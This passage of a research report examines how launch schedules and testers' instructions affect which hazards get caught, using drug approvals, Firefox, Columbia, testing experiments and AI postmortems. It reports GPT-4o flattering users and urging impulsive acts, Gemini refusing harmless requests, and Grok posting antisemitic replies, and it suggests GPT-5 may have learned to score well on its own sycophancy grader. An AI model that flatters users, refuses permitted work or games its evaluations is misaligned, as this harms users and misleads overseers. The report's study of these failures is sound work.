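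Cohen and colleagues think drug approvals peak in December because staff treat the end of a month or a year as a time to finish things. A formal quota would explain this peak poorly. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a rush to improve the annual total should come then. Regulators' official review targets also differ between countries, so they would not produce a common peak in December.

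Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The estimates for the United States and Europe were similar, although the American one was only weakly significant. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the excess was about 24 percent in the United States and 8 percent in Europe. These effects are far smaller than those in the dispute over the FDA's legal deadlines, and the estimates are based on much more data.

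Several checks support haste as the explanation:

- Manufacturers might time their riskiest applications to reach reviewers in December. But drugs that *should* have come up for decision in December, judging by when the company applied, had no more adverse effects than others.
- Regulators might save difficult drugs for the end of the year. December drugs were no more chemically novel, and no more likely to be the first to act on a particular biological target.
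- If reviewers are rushing, a busier December should be worse. When the share of the year's approvals that fell in December was nine percentage points higher, each December drug in the United States had about 10 percent more reported adverse effects.

The study's main weakness is its measure of harm. Doctors, patients and manufacturers file adverse-event reports voluntarily or incompletely, and popular drugs collect more of them. The study could adjust for popularity only in the American data, where the result held. It also lacked data on when regulators rejected drugs, so it could not measure reviewers' full workload in December.

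Their estimate of the deaths involved needs more caution. About 77 drugs won approval each December in the United States and Europe, and a typical drug approved at another time had about 1,200 adverse-event reports, so a 20 percent excess comes to about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6 percent of reports concern deaths, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report names only a suspected drug, so it does not establish that the drug killed the patient. The calculation also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and the authors say the net effect on public welfare is unclear.

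A reviewer in a hurry could finish pending applications by rejecting them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers tend to approve drugs instead because politicians and journalists count approvals, while harm from a bad approval takes years to appear and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who neglects careful work to earn a bonus for punctuality, faces similar incentives. One proposed remedy is to hold year-end approvals for a second review in January.

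None of the drug studies shows which step failed. An application may run to 100,000 pages, and a hurried reviewer may never reach the page with the warning sign. Or the reviewer may notice the danger but approve too high a dose, or leave an interaction with another medicine off the label. In 2012, Carpenter and his colleagues found some support for the second possibility in records of the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines left less time for the late discussions about how to tell doctors and patients about risks.

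### What faster releases did to Firefox

Firefox allows a different comparison, because Mozilla changed its release schedule while making much the same product. Until version 4.0, in March 2011, Mozilla released a major version about once a year, followed by minor ones at irregular intervals. It then switched to a new version every six weeks to keep up with Google's Chrome. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012, and interviewed a Mozilla quality engineer about the results.

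| | Yearly releases (2.0 to 4.0) | Six-weekly releases (5.0 to 13.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests run on a version | almost 1,100 for version 4 | 270 for version 5, about 100 for version 12 |
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Test runs per tester per day (median) | 35 | 120 |
| People who logged tests, in total | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems tested | 12 to 17 | 9 for most versions |

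Testing became narrower and more intensive. The engineer said the team had to "cut the fat" to survive the new schedule. The team kept tests for risky new features and for areas where faults had appeared before, and spent less effort checking that old features still worked. As the search model would predict, it dropped some areas altogether instead of testing everything a little less. The engineer considered this a strength because testers could examine a few areas in depth. This is a sensible way to find faults like those a team has already seen, but it offers little protection against unfamiliar ones.

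The loss of volunteers worried the engineer more. With fewer kinds of people trying the browser on fewer kinds of computer, Mozilla often found that "we don't hear about issues until after release". It nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate. These testers and the tests they ran varied less from one release to the next.

These figures overstate how much testing disappeared. Mozilla automated many basic tests around the time of the switch, and the log the researchers used did not capture every automated run. The log appears to show that Mozilla halved its testing of different language versions, but the engineer said this coverage had grown and moved to automated systems. Projects also change as they age. When Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the passage of time and the length of each release cycle, the fall in the range of tests and the number of testers remained, but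 the shorter cycles alone explained the rise in daily test runs.

The evidence about last-minute testing is mixed. The average test took place a little over a third of the cycle before a release under the yearly schedule, and a fifth of the cycle before a release under the faster one. But testing under the faster schedule was also steadier and rose less sharply before the main releases. The engineer was not convinced that the team had become more driven by deadlines, since in the engineer's experience deadlines had always driven testing.

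Running fewer kinds of test would matter less if Firefox stayed just as reliable. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared the faults that users ran into before and after the change. Users did not run into significantly more faults after a release, and developers fixed faults faster. However, developers fixed a smaller share of the reported faults, and crashes tended to happen sooner after the user started the browser. By August 2011, about 2,600 reported faults had gone untouched since version 4 came out five months earlier.

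A fix that developers finish quickly still has to reach users. da Costa, Treude and colleagues (2017) found that completed fixes took a median of 57 days longer to appear in a Firefox release under the fast schedule than under the slow one. This may be because Mozilla used to put out minor versions between major ones, which let fixes reach users sooner.

On the whole, fast releases did better in these results than a theory of rushed testing would suggest. Users got new features much sooner without a clear rise in faults. A large part of the reason may be that Firefox's new code was tested for longer than the six weeks between releases. Code went first to about 100,000 people who used a nightly version, then to about a million on an early test version, then to about ten million on a beta, and finally to more than 100 million ordinary users. Each stage lasted six weeks, so new code had 12 to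 18 weeks of use before general release. If a feature was not ready, developers switched it off and it waited for the next version, six weeks later.

Firefox is one project, and it changed its testing staff, tools and schedule together, so nobody can say how much the schedule contributed. Mäntylä and colleagues also reviewed studies of other software. They found that companies used rapid releases even for some highly critical systems, but they found little measured evidence for the supposed benefits and drawbacks.

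### The foam strike on *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, after 16 days in orbit, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. Volume 1 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) examined both the physical cause and the decisions around it.

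NASA planned to launch a shuttle on 19 February 2004 with a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The station was far over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the programme on probation. Headquarters gave staff a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. *Columbia*'s science mission did not go to the station, but the shuttles shared staff, facilities and a flight schedule, so a delay to one could delay the rest.

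The hazard was familiar before the launch. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights, and in October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank had struck one of *Atlantis*'s booster rockets. Managers assigned engineers to study the problem but did not class it as an anomaly to be resolved before flying again, and the engineers' report was not due until after the next launch. Those who approved the launch knew that foam could hit the shuttle but did not know, or did not believe, that it could destroy one.

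Once *Columbia* was in orbit, NASA failed at the other two steps. Staff spotted the strike on film the day after launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and three separate requests followed. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort, partly because nobody had established a formal requirement for the pictures. Without them, the engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller.

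Their analysis contained considerable uncertainty, most of which did not reach Ham's team. On 24 January the team heard a short oral summary, which said there was no threat to the safety of the flight. The engineers needed pictures to show that the wing was in danger, but they could not get the pictures without first showing the danger. Brundage complained about this kind of burden of proof in AI launches.

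The Board thought that the 2004 date had influenced many decisions before the flight and might well have affected how managers treated both foam strikes. Ham worried about what the strike meant for the next mission, because examining the foam closely could have delayed its launch. According to the Board, the shuttle programme was mostly concerned about the threat to the schedule, not to the vehicle in orbit. Some managers also believed that they could do nothing about serious damage. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out that a rescue by *Atlantis* would have been difficult but possible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

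This case shows better than the drug studies how a schedule can enter a safety decision, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. The Board started from a disaster and worked backwards, and it had no comparable record of flights on which managers felt the same pressure and caught the problem. *Columbia*'s last flight was the 113th shuttle mission and only the second to end in the loss of a shuttle. Foam had been falling off since the first flight, in 1981, whether schedules were tight or loose. Two decades of foam strikes without a catastrophe could have made managers complacent even without schedule pressure.

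### How far the findings apply to AI

The end-of-year approvals are probably a closer match for an AI launch than the FDA's legal deadlines. An AI company usually sets its own date and can move it without paying a fine, and Cohen and colleagues found signs of haste around dates that carried no fine. The size of the effect is hard to apply to AI companies, because a regulator judges somebody else's product and earns nothing from its sales, while an AI company judges its own, often with a competitor about to launch. That could make the company hurry more. But a company also loses more than a regulator from a bad launch, through lost customers and lawsuits, which should make it more careful about harms that people will trace back to it.

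Nobody could currently repeat the drug studies on AI models. Even 337 drugs were too few to settle the argument about the FDA, and the table of main OpenAI and Anthropic models near the start of this report has only 19 entries. Drugs also stay on the market long enough to build up a safety record. Schick and the other FDA officials counted warnings and withdrawals until 2016 for drugs launched before 2010, whereas GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after about four months.

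Limited previews of AI models already resemble Firefox's testing stages, but its practice of switching off unfinished features is harder to copy. A browser feature usually has its own code, which developers can disable while the rest of the release goes out on time. A model's tendency to flatter users has no separate code to disable, so the company may have to delay or withdraw the whole update.

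The reassuring findings about Firefox's faults also depend on users noticing those faults. A browser crash is obvious, Mozilla can collect an automatic report of it, and a later version can usually fix it. Some AI faults are similar, such as a coding tool stopping halfway through a task, but developers can learn less from frequent releases about slow, hidden and permanent harms.

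## Experiments on hurry, instructions and missed hazards

Experimenters can plant a known fault, show it to many people under different conditions and count how many find it, which an AI company cannot do with a real launch. Some experiments vary what people are supposed to look for, and others vary how long they have to look. A roadmap affects testers mainly like an instruction about what to look for, while a deadline limits their time. Testers at a company usually face both at once, so the effects are hard to separate.

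### When someone names the hazard

Before new code goes into a program, another developer usually reads it for mistakes, which is called code review. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two security flaws in 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. One flaw wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to a log file. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The 150 participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed the code online. Some got no special instruction. The rest read that the researchers were interested in security, and some of these participants also got a checklist.

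| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The security instruction, with or without a checklist, raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. The checklists made no significant difference, although both had items that pointed to the two flaws.

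Reviewers without the instruction often said they had focused on other things, such as whether the code was readable. Three said the weak protection was not their responsibility, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". Engineers who test a new feature at an AI company could easily make the same assumption about the safety team. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emails staff warnings about that mistake.

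Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it. If struggling reviewers were more likely to quit when they had been told to look for security problems, the table overstates the benefit of the instruction. However, a lot of them would have had to quit to produce a gap as large as 3 versus 46 percent.

Instructions have a similar effect on people who write code. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina and colleagues gave 40 computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords, and told half of them to do it securely. Of the 20 who were not told this, two tried to store the passwords securely and neither succeeded. Of the 20 who were told, 14 tried and 12 achieved some level of security.

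When the researchers asked students about the oversight, many said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real company. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) therefore posed as a client and hired freelance developers. The Register (2019) reports that the 43 freelancers were each paid €100 or €200 and did not know the job was research. Asking for security still made a significant difference, so the students' explanation does not account for the effect.

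Instructions are much less useful when the hazard is unfamiliar. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 146 people reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 reviewers, the code was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary input field. For the other 66, it accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Both flaws come from failing to check what users enter, but 65 percent of the first group found theirs, compared with only 21 percent of the second.

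The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of these people might have found the flaw on any second reading. But nobody who looked again reported the ordinary bug that was also in the code, which nearly half of all participants had missed the first time. That suggests most of the new finds were due to the warning rather than the second reading, and that the warning directed people only towards the kind of fault it mentioned.

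If an AI developer asked testers to look for anything dangerous, the testers would probably find more tricks for extracting hacking advice, which they know well, than new ways for a model to harm someone who trusts it.

### Experts who miss what is in front of them

An instruction can also make people miss things. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. One set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83 percent of the radiologists did not notice it.

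The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls this perhaps the best-known study of its kind in radiology. The study is weak evidence about hazards, however, because radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas and the experiment did not test a different instruction.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check seven chest scans for lung cancer, according to the University of Utah. The last scan also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. While searching for lung nodules, 66 percent of the radiologists missed the mass and 30 percent missed the lymph nodes. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3 percent missed the mass and 10 percent the lymph nodes. The researchers ran the two studies separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to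 explain a fall from 66 percent to 3 percent.

Radiologists who were more experienced or better at finding nodules were no less likely to miss the abnormalities. A company therefore cannot count on skilled testers to notice hazards outside their assignment, so it matters what OpenAI had asked its testers to look for before the GPT-4o update. The result also supports Ocasio's attention-based view much better than the littering experiments did, because the radiologists were doing something close to their normal work.

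### When people are in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes the classic experiment on hurry, run in December 1970 at a seminary in Princeton. Forty students each prepared a short talk, then walked to the next building to record it. The experimenters told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, others that the assistant was ready for them, and others that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working with the experimenters. Help was offered by 63 percent of the students with time to spare, 45 percent of those told the assistant was ready, and 10 percent of those told they were late.

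These figures come from small groups, which the averages in the paper imply had 8, 22 and 10 students. The sizes were uneven partly because a mistake in the randomisation put too many students in the middle group. The 10 percent of late students who helped was therefore one person. If four of the eight unhurried students had helped instead of five, the difference between them and the late students would not have been statistically significant on Fisher's exact test. Hurry probably makes people less helpful, but the experiment is far too small to show by how much.

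The same problem affects the paper's other famous result, that the topic of the students' talks had no significant effect on whether they helped. Some were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, the biblical traveller who stops to help an injured stranger, and the rest about careers. In the Good Samaritan group 53 percent helped, against 29 percent in the careers group. With so few students, Darley and Batson could easily have missed a real effect.

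In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man as possibly needing help. Some apparently had not worked this out as they walked past. Others seemed anxious after passing him, and Darley and Batson thought they had kept going because somebody was waiting for them. Hurry did less to stop the students seeing the man than to stop them interpreting what they saw and acting on it. Someone who finds a worrying test result the day before a launch, with colleagues waiting, may be in a similar position.

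Experiments on software testing are closer to the work of AI testers, and they found milder effects. Mäntylä, who led the Firefox testing study, also ran an experiment with 54 students, reported in Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), *Time Pressure*. The students read the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, listed the faults they found and designed tests. Most did this twice, once without time pressure and once under a scoring rule that deducted marks for every minute they took.

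Under pressure, the students finished in roughly two-thirds of the time. They found fewer faults on average (4.32 instead of 4.77, not a significant difference) but more per hour (5.9 instead of 4.3). Students who took longer found more faults, but those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. The researchers concluded that having less time can reduce the number of faults people find, but that feeling pressured does not make them worse at finding faults.

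Adding testers can make up for having less time, at least for faults that appear quickly. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, had 130 students test software by hand, some with a two-hour limit and some with as long as they needed. Five testers with two hours each together found 71 percent more faults than one tester who took 9.9 hours. However, using several testers produces duplicate reports that someone has to sort out. The 2014 paper also acknowledges that the conditions for the two groups were not equal.

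Other results are mixed. Mäntylä and colleagues cite an experiment in which 179 professional auditors worked more efficiently but less effectively under time pressure. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, contrary to what the *Columbia* inquiry might suggest. In another, people choosing software to buy paid less attention to detail when they were short of time, but they searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to justify their choice in writing. A launch review could adopt that requirement with little effort.

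### Does a deadline make testers stick to the plan?

Counting the faults that testers find can miss a change in where they look. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, researchers gave 42 graduate students a specification, which sets out what a program should do, and either 30 or 60 minutes to design tests for the program. They counted how many tests covered behaviour the specification mentioned and how many went beyond it. For example, if the specification says only that a phone number field accepts digits, a test that tries a plus sign goes beyond it. The students designed far more tests of behaviour the specification mentioned, but the shorter limit did not make the imbalance worse.

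Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined that experiment with three replications. In the pooled results, time pressure did significantly increase testers' tendency to stick to the specification, although the results varied from site to site. A specification, like a roadmap, lists what the product is meant to do. The finding is therefore modest evidence that deadlines strengthen a roadmap's effect, so that hazards outside the plan lose more attention than those inside it.

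Testers may not notice how time pressure affects their work. In two experiments with 87 graduate students, *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018) found that time pressure significantly affected the share of the correct tests that students identified, but not how well they thought they had done. The paper concludes that testers overestimate their performance under pressure. If people who test AI systems do the same, their answers will be unreliable when a company asks them after a launch whether they had enough time.

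### Comparing the two effects

The experimental evidence is stronger for instructions than for time limits. Instructions made a large difference to what people found or did in code review, password storage and radiology, and many of the participants were professionals. Time limits had smaller or less consistent effects and were tested mostly on students.

In the 2022 code review experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password but not significantly more likely to find the weak protection, whereas the security instruction helped with both. Reviewers chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful to begin with.

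The experiments do not show that deadlines matter little, mainly because they do not test the theory's main prediction, that slow hazards are the first to be missed. Every planted fault was visible within a few minutes to someone who looked in the right place, and none resembled hazard C, the emotional dependence that builds over weeks. The software experiments also typically cut people's time by only a third or a half, while the company in the search model cut its test window from 30 days to seven.

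The results for instructions may also overstate what a company could achieve. Braz and colleagues could name the right category because they had planted the flaws themselves, whereas an AI developer has to guess. Their 2022 experiment could not measure what else reviewers missed while concentrating on security, because the researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code. The radiology results suggest that reviewers could miss a lot.

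All these experiments observed individuals for minutes or hours, while a company tests a model with many people over weeks or months. One tester's blind spot matters less if a colleague has a different assignment, and somebody may later notice a problem that everybody missed at first. But if all the assignments come from the same roadmap, the testers may share the same blind spot. A tester who finds a problem must also convince whoever decides on the launch, and the fault-finding experiments had nobody in that role.

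A developer could adapt these designs for its own staff by training a known fault into a model, then asking half its testers to check the features on the roadmap and the other half to look for anything that might hurt a user. Within each half, some testers would get two days and the others two weeks. If the testers assigned to the roadmap still missed the fault after two weeks, a later launch date alone would not have helped them find it.

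## Postmortems of launched products

Evidence about what testers miss in real launches comes from postmortems, which companies write after users run into a fault to explain what went wrong and why nobody caught it. One of the most detailed postmortems covers the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had made five major updates to it since May 2024, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. The April update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and praised them far too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

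Engineers had combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. The changes were meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

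*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day when using it. By then, the share of users who returned had become an important measure for the product team.

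OpenAI's model designers then tried the update, and according to the company, some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

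The people in charge therefore had good test scores and happy trial users, but a few testers were uneasy. They decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

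### Which step failed

OpenAI could have formally checked for sycophancy but did not. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's hands-on testers were in much the same position as the code reviewers in the experiments who were not told to look for security flaws, except that some of the testers noticed a problem anyway.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI staff saw the problem. OpenAI described a vague sense that something was off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the specific hazard before the launch. The diagnosis may have become vaguer as it was passed to the people who made the decision, or they may have heard it in full and OpenAI later described it mildly.

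The people at OpenAI who approved the release knew that some testers were uneasy, and overruled them. That decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a company checks on the order of hundreds of signals before such a release, and notes that models often feel slightly odd. If testers say "something is off" before half of all launches and most of those launches go well, a sensible manager will learn to discount the remark. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise this concern before a launch.

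Some warning signs appeared before HH. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Meanwhile, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so the monitoring after launch had much the same gap as the testing before it.

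The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that Altman's remarks on X suggest was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less sycophantic default model until GPT-5 in August. It chose GG during an emergency, but a launch deadline cannot explain why it kept a model with a known fault for more than three months, with only an adjusted system prompt to limit the sycophancy.

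### How the hazard became a test

Besides pledging to block launches over bad behaviour, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It also promised to list known limitations when it announced updates, even small ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) published the first result, 104 days after the April rollout. The company scored its models' answers to a fixed set of messages likely to draw out sycophancy, with lower scores meaning less of it. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

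OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader scored the test, the improvement partly reflects the model learning to score well on that grader. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from real conversations, although OpenAI does not explain how it scored those conversations.

OpenAI took longer to address emotional reliance. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) quotes the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, in which OpenAI reported that early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a connection with the model. That autumn, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use it more. A year after the first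 warning, the GPT-5 system card still listed emotional dependency as an area of research, and OpenAI explained that it was important but rare and hard to measure.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to OpenAI's standard safety tests for future models, more than 14 months after the system card. The sycophancy incident was only one of the reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also mention the joint study and reports of users in crisis, and in August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is about 1.2 million people given 800 million weekly users.

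The company then ran the new tests on a model it had already launched. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 51 percent of the test conversations about emotional reliance and 27 percent of those about delusions, psychosis or mania. The October version scored 98 and 93 percent. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the August scores do not mean that half of all such users got a bad answer. OpenAI had also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes any older model look worse. No one could have known these scores when the August model launched, because the tests did not yet exist.

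OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test than the models they replaced. OpenAI launched them anyway, 16 days after announcing the test, and said it was investigating further. This may have been reasonable, since the faster model still did better than its August predecessor and the slower one improved in A/B tests. But OpenAI gave no score at which it would have delayed the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result could block a release or would only be tracked. The addendum has no section on sycophancy.

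A/B tests are also poor at measuring rare hazards. OpenAI said that its results for sensitive conversations had wide error bars. By its own figures, about 0.03 percent of messages suggest emotional attachment, so a trial with a million messages would include roughly 300. If the old model answered 30 of those badly, the new one would have to answer about 48 badly, or 60 percent more, before chance became an unlikely explanation. With four times as many messages, an increase of less than 30 percent would be enough. A longer trial therefore helps with rare hazards that a company already measures.

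### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Google switched the feature off about three weeks later, after users had shared images of racially diverse Nazis and other historically absurd pictures. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted a request for, say, football players to produce people of varied backgrounds. But the tuning did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, and the model gradually became so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

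Image generators from other companies had drawn criticism for showing professionals as mostly white, and Google's attempt to correct for that bias caused the next scandal. The correction would have improved results on a test suite built from past incidents, but the suite would have missed its side effect.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Bloomberg's sources said the feature had gone through multiple internal reviews, though Google had not tested all the ways it might go wrong (SiliconANGLE, 2024). No company could test them all, but a request for a picture of a Viking is not obscure, and Google failed to check such requests despite having several chances to do so.

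In a memo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. In April, he told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. When Gemini began generating pictures of people again, Google's *New in Gemini* mentioned improved evaluation sets and red teaming exercises.

### Grok's old instructions

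Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies, and xAI took it offline that afternoon.

xAI explained the episode in posts on X, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company said it normally tests a new language model first by itself and then again once it is connected to Grok, with red teaming and with simulated users resembling those on X. But on the night of 7 July, engineers had updated some code that fed into Grok, and the update added a set of old instructions to the system prompt. After removing lines one at a time, xAI blamed three of them, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The bot therefore copied the views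 of extremists who wrote to it. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI did not say whether this update went through its usual tests. If it did not, the company had tested the model and left the surrounding code unchecked. If it did, the tests did not include the right conversations. Afterwards the company simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and checks before release.

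In an earlier incident in May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether testing before either update had shown any sign of trouble. Reviewing prompt edits may do little when a change elsewhere in the code alters the prompt.

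Other accounts of the cause differ from xAI's. Czopek (2025) points out that over the 4 July weekend the company had published new instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, yet on 12 July Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). If Musk was right, deleting the old instructions fixed only part of the problem.

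### Three faults in Claude Code

The harm in Anthropic's case was much milder, but the company gave more detail about how long it tested. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become less intelligent. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes.

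On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default setting for how long the model thinks, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it accepted the trade. Users objected, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The people who made the decision knew about the loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind.

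The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had taken earlier actions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to notice. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after users reported the symptoms.

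The third change came with the launch of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. The company tested this instruction for multiple weeks and saw no decline. When it investigated the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Running the original tests for longer would probably not have revealed the drop.

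Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt and to have more staff use the version of the tool that customers use. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a change runs before it reaches everyone.

| Case | What the company tested | What it missed | Who saw it first | Step that failed | Tests or checks added |
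|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Skills, safety against malicious users, users' preferences | Sycophancy | Some of OpenAI's own testers | Looked for, then acted on | Sycophancy tests; later, emotional reliance and mental health |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Multiple internal reviews; tuned against known problems | Variety where history rules it out; needless refusals | Users | Looked for | Better evaluation sets, more red teaming |
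| Grok, July 2025 | The model and its connection to X; unclear for this update | Old instructions that made it copy extremists | Unclear; xAI staff noticed the next morning | Probably looked for | Simulations of the posts that set it off; more monitoring |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests, weeks of tests on a prompt | A memory bug and a harmful length limit; underrated the cost of less thinking | Users | Looked for twice, acted on once | Broad tests for each prompt change, soak periods |

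### Was the schedule to blame?

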